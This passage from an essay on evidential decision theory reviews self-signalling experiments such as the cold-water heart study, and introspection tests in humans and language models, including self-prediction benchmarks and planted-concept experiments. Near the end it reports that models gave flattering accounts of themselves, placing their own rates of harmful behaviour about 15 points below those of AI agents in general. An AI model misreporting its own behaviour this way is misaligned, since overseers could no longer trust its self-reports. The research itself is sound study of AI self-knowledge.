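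*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) examines agents whose hypotheses can include a correct description of themselves. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, which combines a policy for the agent with an environment. The agent updates its beliefs about universes after each act and each observation. Its predictions of its own acts form its self-model, which therefore depends on both what it observes and what it does.

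The convergence theorem requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's mixture of hypotheses assigns every history at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability that the true universe assigns it. Under this condition, the agent's predictions of both its acts and its observations converge to the true probabilities with probability one, so the agent eventually learns to predict its own policy without reading it.

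Whether this changes what the agent does depends on its initial beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agent initially regards its policy and its environment as independent, it behaves exactly like an agent that learns about the world only from observations. For the man, independence would mean that his aunt's will had nothing to do with his kindness.

They also give an example in which the two are related. Two identical agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, and each cares only about the current round. A player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Neither agent knows that the other is a copy, but each gives this some initial probability α. Otherwise, it thinks, the other's policy is an independent draw from the same pool as its own. Let m be the probability that a policy from the pool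 would have defected in every round so far. The agents start to cooperate when

α / (1 − α) > m.

At this point, the other agent becomes more likely than not to be a copy. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose α is 0.2, a tenth of the policies in the pool always defect, and half of the rest stop defecting after each round.

| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Probability that the other is a copy |
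|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 |

The agents defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on. If α were below 1/11, they would defect forever. Each agent needs its own record as well as the other's, because only a match between the two suggests that the other agent is a copy. The man's record weakened the evidence his next act provided, because he was learning his type from it. Here the record strengthens that evidence, because each agent is learning how closely the other's choices match its own. A causal agent with the same record would still defect, since cooperating doesn't make the other agent cooperate.

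### Acts the agent has never taken

The convergence theorem covers only histories that the agent's own policy produces. If the man always helps, his predictions about what follows helping will become accurate, but he will never test his beliefs about refusing.

Because EDT can't evaluate an act with probability zero, Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning the agent gives every possible history and act a probability above zero. An agent with a fixed policy may still become certain of its acts in the limit. For that case, they define its beliefs about an untaken act as the limit of the beliefs of slightly less certain agents. But different ways of approaching the limit can give different answers.

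Two models of a single round of the same prisoner's dilemma can each give mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε but assign the remaining ε differently. The first assigns it to mutual defection, and the second to the agent defecting alone. As ε shrinks to zero, the probability of mutual cooperation approaches 1 in both models, but defecting is still worth 1 in the first and 3 in the second, while cooperating is worth 2 in both. No record of mutual cooperation could show which model is right.

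An agent with the optimistic model would defect and soon find out whether it was right, while one with the pessimistic model would keep cooperating and never find out. Unfounded fears about untried acts can therefore last much longer than unfounded hopes. Meulemans and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for agents that have to learn what rewards their acts bring. In any environment, any fixed deterministic policies are optimal under some beliefs that experience never contradicts. For example, an agent may be convinced that any departure from its habits would be a catastrophe.

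Curiosity may not be enough to correct such a belief. A Bayesian agent will try something new if what it might learn is valuable enough. But suppose it sees a 99 per cent chance that trying an act will lose 1,000, and a 1 per cent chance that it will reveal a gain of 1 a day for the next 10,000 days. Trying the act is worth −990 + 100 = −890, so the agent reasonably doesn't try it. Meulemans and colleagues mention a more active method, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. This agent would try the act about once in a hundred picks. Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting such methods to agents that treat their own acts as evidence for future work.

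A fixed exploration rate is simpler. Over time it shows what usually follows each act, provided that the agent survives. (Paul can't safely learn about his button by pressing it at random.)

But random acts contain no information about the agent's type. Suppose the man always helps except when a die tells him to refuse. Kind and unkind men who live like this refuse equally often, so his probability of being kind stays at 0.5 after a refusal. That is correct for refusals that come from the die. But he is now considering a deliberate refusal, and his record contains none. If he still uses 0.5, he is assuming that his choice would reveal no more about him than the die did.

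Exploration also tests single acts, but some outcomes depend on the whole policy. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) describes test environments that simulate the agent to find out what it would do. In one, the agent moves from room to room, and a quarter of the rooms contain a button. The agent gains 1 point for pressing a button and loses 1 for leaving it alone. In a room without a button, it loses 1 point if it would have pressed one and gains 1 if it wouldn't have.

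An agent that always presses averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points a room, and one that never presses averages +0.5. But if an agent that usually presses leaves a single button alone by chance, it loses a point at once and is still disposed to press in the next room. The agent therefore learns to press from its random deviations. Its record is enough for it to learn what its habit is, but as long as the habit stays the same, nothing in the record shows that the losses in the empty rooms depend on that habit.

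Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms in this environment for 100,000 steps each. Three averaged between −0.45 and −0.50 points a step, and the best averaged −0.24. An agent that decided by tossing a coin would have averaged zero.

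## The cold-water experiment: choosing an act for what it says about oneself

If the man whose neighbour asked for help gave it only to think well of himself, he could learn nothing about his kindness from giving it. Yet people sometimes seem to act for such reasons. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that indicate a good outcome even when the acts do not help cause it.

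The volunteers were 38 undergraduates, who thought they were helping with research on how rapid changes in temperature affect heart rate after exercise. Each student held a forearm in a chest of circulating cold water for as long as they could bear. The experimenters then told them that there are two types of heart, that people with the worse type have poorer health and shorter lives, and that exercise reveals the type by changing how well a person tolerates cold. Some students were told that a good heart raises tolerance after exercise, and the others that a good heart lowers it. Charts of the lifespans for each type made the story more convincing. After a minute on an exercise bicycle, the students put their arms back in the water.

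Most students' tolerance changed in the direction they thought meant a healthy heart. Exercise, practice or a numb arm could also change how long people last, but these would affect both groups in the same way. The two groups differed only in what the experimenters had told them.

Most students also denied making any conscious effort to change the result. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) reports that a "significant minority" admitted trying, and that these students were pessimistic about their hearts. A Stanford University News Service account of a colloquium where Tversky discussed the study describes them as a few people who had less confidence in the diagnosis than the others. The difference matters a little, because a student who merely distrusts the test should go back to her original opinion of her heart, not adopt a worse one. Both descriptions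 rest on few answers, since a minority of 38 students is at most 18.

The experiment has the structure of the smoking lesion. The heart, like the lesion, influences both what the person does and how long she lives, and enduring more cold doesn't improve the heart. The experiment is less tidy in that students who thought a good heart raises tolerance had to bear more pain to get a sign of a good heart, while the others could get one by taking their arms out early.

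In a second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which group of voters decides the margin of victory in an election. Only one theory let the students imagine that their voting could induce like-minded people to vote too. Students who read that theory were more likely to say they would vote, although a single vote had the same effect on the election under both theories. These students only stated an intention, which is much easier than holding an arm in cold water.

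### Why the denial matters

Tversky called denial "an essential step" towards concluding that one is in better health. Invented figures show why. Suppose a student thinks she has an even chance of having a good heart. Among people who don't try to influence the test, 80 per cent of those with good hearts and 20 per cent of the others last longer in the water after exercise. People who try always last longer, whatever their heart type, and both types are equally likely to try.

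If she lasts longer and is sure she didn't try, her probability of having a good heart rises to 0.8. If she knows that she tried, it stays at 0.5. If she thinks there is an even chance that she tried, it is

(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6.

She can therefore become more confident that her heart is good by persuading herself that she probably didn't try. If she lowers her probability of having tried to 0.1, her probability of a good heart rises to about 0.75. Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014) propose in *Effort denial in self-deception* that people do something like this. In their model, people divide their belief between two explanations of what they did, that they chose it freely and that something outside their conscious control caused it. Self-deceivers then shift belief toward whichever explanation suits them.

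These figures also show that EDT doesn't recommend what the students did, at least to a student who understands her own motive. If she is considering whether to try, she already knows that she would last longer because she tried. Her probability of a good heart is 0.5 whether she tries or not, so under EDT she has no reason to bear the extra pain. Knowing her motive has the same effect as feeling a tickle. EDT could recommend holding on only if she didn't see why she was doing it.

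Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether the students who denied trying were deceiving themselves on purpose. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, argues that self-deception usually doesn't require an intention to deceive oneself, because a wish can bias how people notice and interpret evidence. He cites an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda in which 75 women and 86 men read that caffeine causes a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the claim less convincing than women who consumed little, but heavy consumption didn't make the men more sceptical. A wish that the claim were false could explain the women's response without any intention to deceive themselves.

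Mele explains the cold-water result similarly, in a passage that Mijović-Prelec and Prelec quote. The wish for a healthy heart made the students try to change their tolerance and also made them believe that they weren't trying. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that this attributes too much to the wish, because the students had to produce evidence, while Kunda's women only had to interpret it. They argue that for a student to produce the evidence, something in her must register both how long she would naturally last and how long she needs to last.

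The reply is reasonable, but it leaves out a simpler possibility. Hope might have made the water hurt less for students who wanted high tolerance and more for those who wanted low tolerance. A student would then have stopped both times when the pain became too much, and her denial would have been true. Her result would still have been a poor sign of her heart's condition, because hope had influenced it.

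### Bodner and Prelec's model

In 1995 Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec proposed a model of people who choose acts partly for what the acts reveal about them. It applies to a type that matters to the person, that she can't discover by introspection, and that her acts might reveal. Let t be her actual type. The value of an act x to her is

W(x) = u(x, t) + λ × Σ v(k) × P(k | x).

The first term is the ordinary utility of the act to a person of her type. In the second, v(k) is how pleasant it would be to discover that she is type k, P(k | x) is the probability she assigns to being that type after doing x, and the sum covers every type she might be. The weight λ measures how much she cares about this news. If λ is zero, she does what she enjoys most.

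The second term looks like EDT, but Mijović-Prelec and Prelec warn against confusing the two. In their model, the person's actual type enters the first term even though she doesn't know it. An EDT agent can use only what it believes, so it would have to average the first term over the types it might be. Abram Demski's smoking robots are closer to the model, because their hidden desires also influence their choices directly. A smoke-lover's calculation is the formula for W with λ equal to 1, an ordinary utility of 10 for smoking and a value of −100 for being a smoke-lover.

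One commenter had objected that the robots were inconsistent because they relied on desires they were unsure they had. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec avoid this problem by dividing the person into two parts. One part responds to the person's real desires and chooses the act. The other sees only the act, infers what kind of person would have done it, and produces pleasure or disappointment accordingly. As a description of behavior, this doesn't require the whole person to be consistent.

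The model also needs an assumption about how she interprets her own acts. If she takes them at *face value*, she overlooks her wish for good news and assumes she did whatever had the most ordinary utility for her. If she *discounts* them, she knows about this wish and allows for it, as she might when judging the generosity of a politician in front of cameras.

### How much a gift reveals

In an invented example, half of all people are generous and half are selfish. Giving to charity has an ordinary utility of 1 for generous people and −2 for selfish people, and refusing is worth 0 to both. Being certain that one is generous is worth 3, being certain that one is selfish is worth 0, and λ is 1.

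Taken at face value, giving is something only a generous person would do, so anyone who gives becomes certain that she is generous. Giving is then worth 1 + 3 = 4 to a generous person and −2 + 3 = 1 to a selfish one. Refusing is worth 0 to either, because it would convince her that she is selfish. Every selfish person therefore gives and wrongly concludes that she is generous.

People who discount can't all do this. If every selfish person gave, giving would leave the probability of being generous at one half. It would be worth −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 to a selfish person, who would do better to refuse. But if no selfish person gave, giving would prove generosity, and every selfish person would want to give. So some give and some refuse. If a share s of them give, the probability that a giver is generous is 1 / (1 + s), and selfish people are indifferent when

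−2 + 3 / (1 + s) = 0, which gives s = 0.5.

Half of the selfish people give, and a giver is generous with probability 2/3.

With discounting, the wish for good news makes nobody better off than if every selfish person had refused. Selfish people get 0 whether they give or not. Generous people get 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 4, because some selfish people now give too, which makes giving weaker evidence of generosity. These selfish givers are a quarter of the population, and each loses 2 by giving, yet on average people think no better of themselves.

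Results change with the value of being certain that one is generous.

| Value of certainty | Selfish people who give, at face value | Selfish people who give, with discounting | Giver is generous, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 1 |
| 2.5 | all | 25% | 0.80 |
| 3 | all | 50% | 0.67 |
| 3.5 | all | 75% | 0.57 |
| 5 | all | all | 0.50 |

In the last row, everybody gives, so giving reveals nothing, but nobody dares to refuse because refusing would reveal selfishness. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec illustrate this with a doctoral student who had little to show for about six years of work. Over sherry, she announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. A friend laughed and said she never would, and she threw her sherry at him. She may have believed her announcement, or perhaps she only needed to avoid saying the opposite, which she would have believed at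 once.

An EDT agent that didn't know its type would refuse to give, even if it were generous. Like the robots that scored outcomes consistently, generous and selfish agents would all do the same calculation, so giving would be no evidence of generosity. Giving would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) + 1.5 = 1, and refusing would be worth 1.5. In Bodner and Prelec's model, by contrast, generous people give because they enjoy it, and they don't need to know that they are the type who does.

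### Guessing at Korean characters

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested the model on 85 Princeton students who were unfamiliar with Korean writing. In the first phase, each student classified each of 100 Korean characters as more male-like or more female-like. An answer was correct if it matched what most of an earlier group had said, and each correct answer earned two cents. The students never learned which answers were correct.

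In the second phase, they saw the same characters in a different order. Before each one appeared, they guessed whether it would be male or female, and then they classified it. Correct guesses and correct classifications again earned two cents each. In one group, the three students who classified most accurately would also win $40. In the other group, the three who guessed most accurately would win it.

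Suppose a student has guessed "male" and then sees a character that looks female to her. If she calls it male, she can feel that she guessed correctly. This doesn't make the guess any more accurate, and it probably costs her two cents. To see when the model predicts that she will do it anyway, let a be the value of a correct guess and c the value of a correct classification, including any effect on her hopes of the bonus. If she discounts and always confirms her guesses, confirming one leaves its probability of being right at one half, while admitting an error would bring that probability down to zero. Even if she is privately sure that the character is female, she calls it male when

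λ × a × 0.5 > c, that is, when λ > 2c / a.

If a correct guess and a correct classification are worth the same, λ must exceed 2. If the guess is worth ten times as much, λ only has to exceed 0.2. The model therefore predicts more false confirmations when the bonus rewards guessing.

| Second classification | Bonus for classifying | Bonus for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to match the guess | 18.3% | 23.4% |
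| Changed away from the guess | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Unchanged, guess right | 42.2% | 43.8% |
| Unchanged, guess wrong | 27.8% | 24.3% |

People change their minds about such characters anyway, so changes away from the guess serve as a baseline. Changes toward the guess exceeded this baseline by 6.6 percentage points when the bonus was for classifying and by 14.8 points when it was for guessing. The share of students with a statistically significant individual bias rose from 53 to 73 per cent.

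The students lost very little by this. Among the thirty with a strong bias, average accuracy fell from 66.2 per cent in the first phase to 62.8 per cent in the second, a loss of about seven cents each over 100 characters. Part of the bias may have come from simply pressing the same key twice, which would be more tempting when accurate classification mattered less. The students' confidence gives some evidence against this explanation, because it rose after classifications that confirmed a guess and fell after those that didn't.

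Changes in confidence also suggested that some students took their acts at face value while others discounted them. The 20 students with a moderate bias became more confident after confirming a guess. Those with a strong bias did not, although they became slightly less confident after admitting an error. They confirmed 76 per cent of their guesses, which is hard to believe of somebody guessing at random. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec conclude that these students were probably partly aware of what they were doing and, like the doctoral student, confirmed their guesses mainly to avoid bad news. However, the study didn't measure awareness directly, and the changes in confidence were small.

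### The rival account: choices as interventions

In the model, people always learn about themselves from their acts, even if they sometimes allow for their motives. Another account starts from the opposite assumption. Someone who pushes a barometer's needle down doesn't expect a storm, because she knows she moved it herself. She has *intervened* instead of observing. If people regarded all their choices as interventions, they would take no act as a sign of its usual causes. The cold-water students would then have had no reason to change how long they lasted, which agrees with CDT.

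Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, use this distinction to explain why some people do change their behaviour. They suggest that self-deceivers intervene but choose to view what they did as an observation. They expected people to manage this only when the situation was vague enough to allow either view. In four experiments, participants tracked dots as quickly as they could after learning that speed was a sign of above-average or below-average intelligence. Some then received precise figures about their performance and others vague descriptions. Self-deception appeared only with the vague descriptions.

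This result seems to favour the intervention account over the face-value version of self-signalling. Someone who took her speed at face value should find an exact figure at least as good a sign of intelligence as a vague one. A defender of self-signalling could reply that exact figures make people more aware of their motives, so they discount more. The defender would find it harder to explain why the diagnostic value of the feedback made no difference, because in Bodner and Prelec's model people should care more about an act the more it reveals. The experiment with Korean characters can't settle the matter, because those students received no feedback and so had all the vagueness that the intervention account requires.

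Fernbach and colleagues later ran an experiment closer to the original. Women changed how much pain they tolerated when they believed that tolerance was a sign of their future skin quality, but their ratings of their own effort suggested the opposite change. Those ratings might have been honest if hope had changed how much the procedure hurt, but pain can't explain why the same pattern appeared when participants searched for hidden pictures and believed that their performance revealed their self-control.

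*Causality and Self-Signaling in Economic Games* extends the idea to cooperation between several players in real time. It suggests that some choices that seem irrational make sense if players value the signals they receive from their own behaviour.

### What people should do

None of these experiments shows that people follow EDT. A student in the cold-water experiment may want a good heart, but she may also want to believe that she has one. Holding on can cause the belief but not the good heart. CDT could therefore recommend holding on for the relief, if she will take the result at face value afterwards. The smoking lesion excludes this motive, because Susan cares about having cancer and not about the moment she finds out. An experimenter could try to separate the two motives by telling students in advance that they will never learn how long they lasted.

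Relief can also do harm later, because someone who has persuaded herself that her heart is healthy may ignore a pain in her chest. The philosopher Kent Bach gave a milder example at the Stanford colloquium. Researchers had reported that baldness is correlated with heart disease, probably because male hormones influence both, and Bach thought that some men who hadn't minded being bald might begin treating it. A man who buys a lotion for this reason knows why his hair is growing back, so the new hair is no evidence about his heart, and he would be better off spending the money on something else.

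Jean-Pierre Dupuy, the philosopher who organised the colloquium, defended people who choose acts as signs. He thought there are two forms of rationality, planning for future benefits and seeking evidence now of a fate already decided. His example was the early Calvinists, who believed that God had chosen at birth whom to save but still considered good works essential as a sign of having been chosen. Tversky and Quattrone had argued in 1985 that a Calvinist might be even more strongly motivated than a Catholic, because a single sinful deed would show that he wasn't chosen.

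Dupuy is right that the motive is common and powerful, but this alone doesn't make it a good reason. If a Calvinist does good works only for reassurance, and people who aren't chosen would do the same, the works reassure him only while he overlooks his motive. He might reply that God foresaw his motives too, and that only the chosen persevere. His problem would then resemble Newcomb's, which the experiments can't resolve.

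*A Response to Prelec* discusses three cases in which ordinary utility favours an act but the news it brings counts against it: a Calvinist considering one pleasant sin, a former smoker considering one cigarette, and a nation considering whether to spend money on something like roads, which would bring greater public benefits than helping orphans. The former smoker seems to have the best reason to care about the news. If smoking one cigarette makes her think that she is still a smoker, she may smoke another tomorrow, and CDT also counts that effect. The Calvinist's sin has no effect on whether he was chosen for salvation. A nation that builds the roads may learn that it cares less about orphans than it had thought, but the orphans lose the money whether or not it learns this.

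Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that people may even benefit from being unable to see their own motives. One more day's work brings a dissertation very little closer to completion, so a person writing one has to reward herself in order to continue. If she could reward herself for good intentions, she might never write anything. Intentions are less likely to lead to the reward if the part of her mind that gives it can observe only what she has done, although she may still get it by telling people she is nearly finished.

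## Tests of how well people and language models know their own choices

Every version of the tickle defence assumes that agents know a good deal about what motivates them. Experiments can test how well people and machines know their own motives.

The tickle defence requires an agent to have information about her choices that her conduct alone wouldn't reveal. The test is whether she explains or predicts her choices better than an outsider who has seen the same behaviour. A correct self-description isn't enough, because she could have inferred it from her own behaviour. If a woman says that she chose her flat for its quiet street, she may have felt drawn to the quiet while choosing, or she may have noticed afterwards that every flat she liked was on a quiet street. A friend who came to the viewings could have noticed that too. An agent who does better than the outsider probably has *privileged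 access*, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates with hunger. A person can tell that she is hungry without watching herself, while other people have to infer it from her expression or her words.

### People who miss what moved them

In their classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which something had changed how people behaved, and concluded that people often can't report the change or its cause.

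In one of these experiments (Valins and Ray, 1967), people with a phobia of snakes watched a series of slides. Some slides showed snakes, and others showed the word "shock" and were followed by an electric shock. The participants also heard a rhythmic sound that sped up for the shock slides but never for the snakes. One group mistakenly believed that the sound was their own amplified heartbeat, while a second group knew that it had nothing to do with them. The experimenters then asked everyone to approach a 30-inch boa constrictor and touch it if they could. Those who had believed they were hearing their own heartbeat went closer than the others.

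Valins and Ray explained this by a kind of self-observation: people whose hearts don't race at pictures of snakes may conclude that they aren't so afraid of snakes. But although the participants' behaviour had changed, their answers showed no sign of that conclusion when the experimenters asked directly how frightened they were.

Most of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed had the same pattern. Few of the papers gave the correlation between reports and behaviour, so Nisbett and Wilson asked the researchers for it. Three still had the data, and in all three cases the correlation was close to zero. Three cases is a small sample, and a direct question about fear may be too coarse to detect a small change.

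Nisbett and Wilson thought that people who explain their own behaviour mostly apply a theory about what usually causes such behaviour. Their explanations will be right if the real cause is plausible and easy to notice, but not if it is something like a false heartbeat. Observers can apply the same theory, so Nisbett and Wilson took the similarity between participants' reports and observers' guesses as evidence for their view.

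*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that this similarity confounds the test. A man who says he bought an umbrella because it was raining may have access to his reasons, even though a passer-by would guess the same. The paper also calls the review selective and argues that cues about the experimenters' expectations could explain some of the data. A fairer test would compare the accuracy of subjects and outsiders in cases where outsiders can't simply guess the answer.

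### People who know what they weigh

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, with nine attributes for each option. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. For each person, Morris and colleagues estimated the actual weights from the choices and correlated them with the reported weights.

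| Choices | Average correlation | Leaving out people who used only one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The last column matters because about half of the people who chose homes relied on a single attribute and could score a perfect 1 by naming it.

Morris and colleagues also recruited observers, showed them all of a participant's choices, and paid them for accurate estimates of that participant's weights. The participants were more accurate about themselves than the observers were about them. Perhaps the observers were less attentive because they were bored by reading a hundred of someone else's choices between homes. Still, a defender of the tickle defence would hope for this result.

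Morris and colleagues' result contradicts Nisbett and Wilson less than it may seem to, because the methods differ. Valins and Ray disguised the cause they were studying, and each participant experienced only one version of the experiment, so participants couldn't compare how they behaved with and without the false heartbeat. Morris and colleagues showed people the nine attributes and asked about those nine. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) distinguishes reporting an attribute that one perceived from identifying the cues that produced the perception. Someone may know that she chose a home because it looked bright without knowing that it looked bright because the photographer used a flash.

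A lesion that works through desire might show up in the weights that people report. A lesion that affects judgement is more like the flash, and here another result from Morris and colleagues is less encouraging. They asked people how they had turned their weights into choices, for example whether they had used a shortcut such as considering only the most important attribute. The answers were only weakly related to the methods inferred from people's choices, with standardised coefficients of 0.22 to 0.27, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for the weights. Some of the difference may arise because it is hard to tell from someone's choices which shortcut they used. But the result fits Horwich's worry about the mechanism behind a choice.

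The reports also came after the hundred choices, too late to serve as a tickle.

A student thesis by Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge. Its 471 participants each made 27 choices between foods with nine attributes and ranked the attributes by importance. Only 12.9 per cent ranked first the attribute estimated to have mattered most in their choices, compared with 11.1 per cent expected by chance. However, 27 choices are very little evidence of how much each of nine attributes mattered, so some participants may have been right about themselves when the estimate was wrong.

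### Language models that predict themselves

Demski's robots were partly an extrapolation from the AI systems of 2017. Unlike them, language models (programs trained to continue text) readily describe themselves. These descriptions could come from introspection, but they could also come from the models' training text or from what the models have just written.

Self-observation is easily confused with introspection in tests of whether a model knows its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a model that correctly identified its temperature after writing a sentence. This looked like introspection until other researchers found that the model's answer followed the style of the sentence and not the setting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models predict their own temperature no better than they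 predict that of other models.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report better self-prediction. Their test, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

- predicting which word the model will write at a given place, from the first to the tenth, in its answer to a prompt
- predicting which side it will take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length
- working out which of five versions of a question led to an answer it gave
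- writing clues from which a fresh copy of the model can guess a secret word.

The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so they couldn't write the full answer first and then copy the prediction from it. They named the right word 38 to 60 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Other models then tried to predict the same behaviour, and on average they were less accurate than the models predicting themselves (p = 0.021).

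However, Naphade and colleagues had not trained the peers on the target's behaviour, and a peer trained on a thousand of the target's answers might have done as well as the target. A model may also predict its next words by beginning to compute its answer, which would give it the right words without any information about why it is going to write them.

On the ethical dilemmas, GPT 5.2's forecasts predicted its considered choices more accurately than its immediate answers did. But in a different model, Naphade and colleagues found that asking for a forecast spread the model's attention more widely over the text of the dilemma, and they suggest that this leads to a more careful analysis. If so, GPT 5.2's forecasts may be more accurate because it has considered the dilemma more carefully, rather than because it knows itself.

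Some machine experiments on introspection compare a model's knowledge of itself with an outsider's. Introspect-Bench did this in March 2026, and Felix Binder and colleagues had already made a stricter comparison in 2024. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, they trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model, the outsider, on data about the first one's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own behaviour more accurately. A forum post in August 2026 complained that machine experiments on introspection never include such a comparison, which may be true of the posts it surveyed, all from one forum.

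Two later studies with well-informed outsiders found no such advantage. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked about causes, which is closer to what the tickle defence needs. They searched for odd behaviour in language models and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, the model Gemma misdescribed which numbers a short piece of code could return in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30. The names had misled it, much as the false heartbeat misled the people who were afraid of snakes.

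Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict which edits would change their own answers, and also trained each to predict this about the other. Each model's predictions about itself were no better than the other model's predictions about it. Training improved both models' predictions a great deal, so each was learning something about the causes of its own answers, but the other model could learn it equally well.

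In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested twelve models on nine kinds of behaviour, such as giving up a correct answer when the user objects. The models predicted how often they would show each behaviour in different conditions, for instance on questions from different academic subjects. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

| What the predictor saw | Model asked about itself | Comparison |
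|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |
| The model's own record in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 (another model, reading the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |

The middle row shows the test that this section began with, in which the outsider did better. The outsider was always the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been better at reading records than the smaller models in the study. But the models also did no better with their own record than with another model's, so they don't seem to have added any private information to it. Asking a model about itself did clearly make its answers more flattering. Where a high rate was harmful, the models put their own rate about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general.

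Blandfort and Pawar also trained some models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so their predictions partly described how they used to behave. Eells's agent had a similar problem, because its beliefs changed when it noticed them.

These results may be compatible. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a feature of a single answer is present in the computation that produces that answer, but that no single computation contains a rate across many situations. A model might then have some access to its next act but very little to its policy.

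Accurate self-reports alone don't show whether a model introspects. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) finds that, after training, models report the weights behind their choices about as accurately as the people who chose homes, but it leaves open whether the models introspect to do so. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), models' past behaviour predicted their further choices well, but their stated reasons only partly matched what had driven those choices.

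### Planted concepts

An experimenter can also change a model's internal activity and test whether the model detects the change. In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, recorded how a model's internal activity differed when it processed text about a concept, such as bread, and added that difference to its activity during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told the model in its instructions that a researcher might have planted a "thought". With the best settings, the most successful models detected and correctly named the planted concept in about 20 per cent of trials.

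Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large models, Qwen and Llama. The results depended on the layer, or stage of the computation, at which they planted the concept. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported a planted thought in 53.9 per cent of its intelligible answers but named the right concept in only 13.9 per cent. In the trials with nothing planted, 30 with Qwen and 50 with Llama, neither model reported a planted thought.

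When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something unusual has happened but not what it is, and then guess. In another experiment, they made it look as if the model had said the planted word earlier in the conversation. This helped the models name the concept more than it helped them notice it, as one would expect if naming depends partly on self-observation.

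Qwen's claims to notice planted thoughts may partly reflect a tendency to say yes. With one setting that worked well, it also claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel that it had hands. It claimed to notice planted thoughts more often than that, so a tendency to say yes doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which they didn't change the model's internal activity but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Models that could detect planted thoughts often reported one here too. When they could choose between a changed prompt, a planted thought and no change, they couldn't reliably tell the first two apart. They may therefore be detecting anything unusual, not planted thoughts specifically.

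Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which models learn to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input did about as well as the model, so predicting the labels didn't require privileged access. When Singh and colleagues rearranged the labels so that the meaning of the input no longer helped, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label. They conclude that the evidence so far is not enough to show that language models monitor themselves.

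They also argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a separate process that represents the model's other processes, and that privileged access isn't enough to show this. The tickle defence doesn't need introspection in this sense, because any informative sign will serve as a tickle. The confusion between prompts and planted thoughts is a bigger problem for the defence, because an agent that can't tell where an odd inclination comes from may not know which cause it is a sign of.

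### From accurate reports to screening off

An agent can know itself better than any outsider and still learn something further from its own act, as Susan would if her reports were right 90 per cent of the time. To measure screening off, an experimenter would have to know the hidden cause, record what the agent reports before it chooses, and check whether the choice still predicts the cause among agents that gave the same report. None of the experiments described here did this, so none by itself shows that introspection screens off an act from its hidden causes.

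Planted concepts would suit such an experiment, because the experimenter controls the cause. Suppose there is a planted concept in half of all trials and the model notices it 53.9 per cent of the time, as Qwen did at its best layer, with no false alarms. Suppose also, with invented figures, that it then chooses some act with probability 0.8 if the concept is there and 0.2 if it isn't, whatever it has reported. If it has reported a planted thought, the concept is certainly there, and the choice reveals nothing more. If it has reported nothing, the probability of a planted concept is

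(0.461 × 0.8) / (0.461 × 0.8 + 0.2) ≈ 0.65 if it chooses the act, and

(0.461 × 0.2) / (0.461 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.10 if it doesn't.

Introspection reduces the gap from 0.6 to about 0.55. The tickle is fully effective when the model detects it, but hardly helps otherwise.

Even the perfect half of this result depends on the model giving no false alarms. If the model falsely reported a planted thought in 5 per cent of ordinary trials, a report would leave a gap of about 0.25 between the two choices. A model with that rate would still have about a one in five chance of completing 30 ordinary trials without a false alarm.
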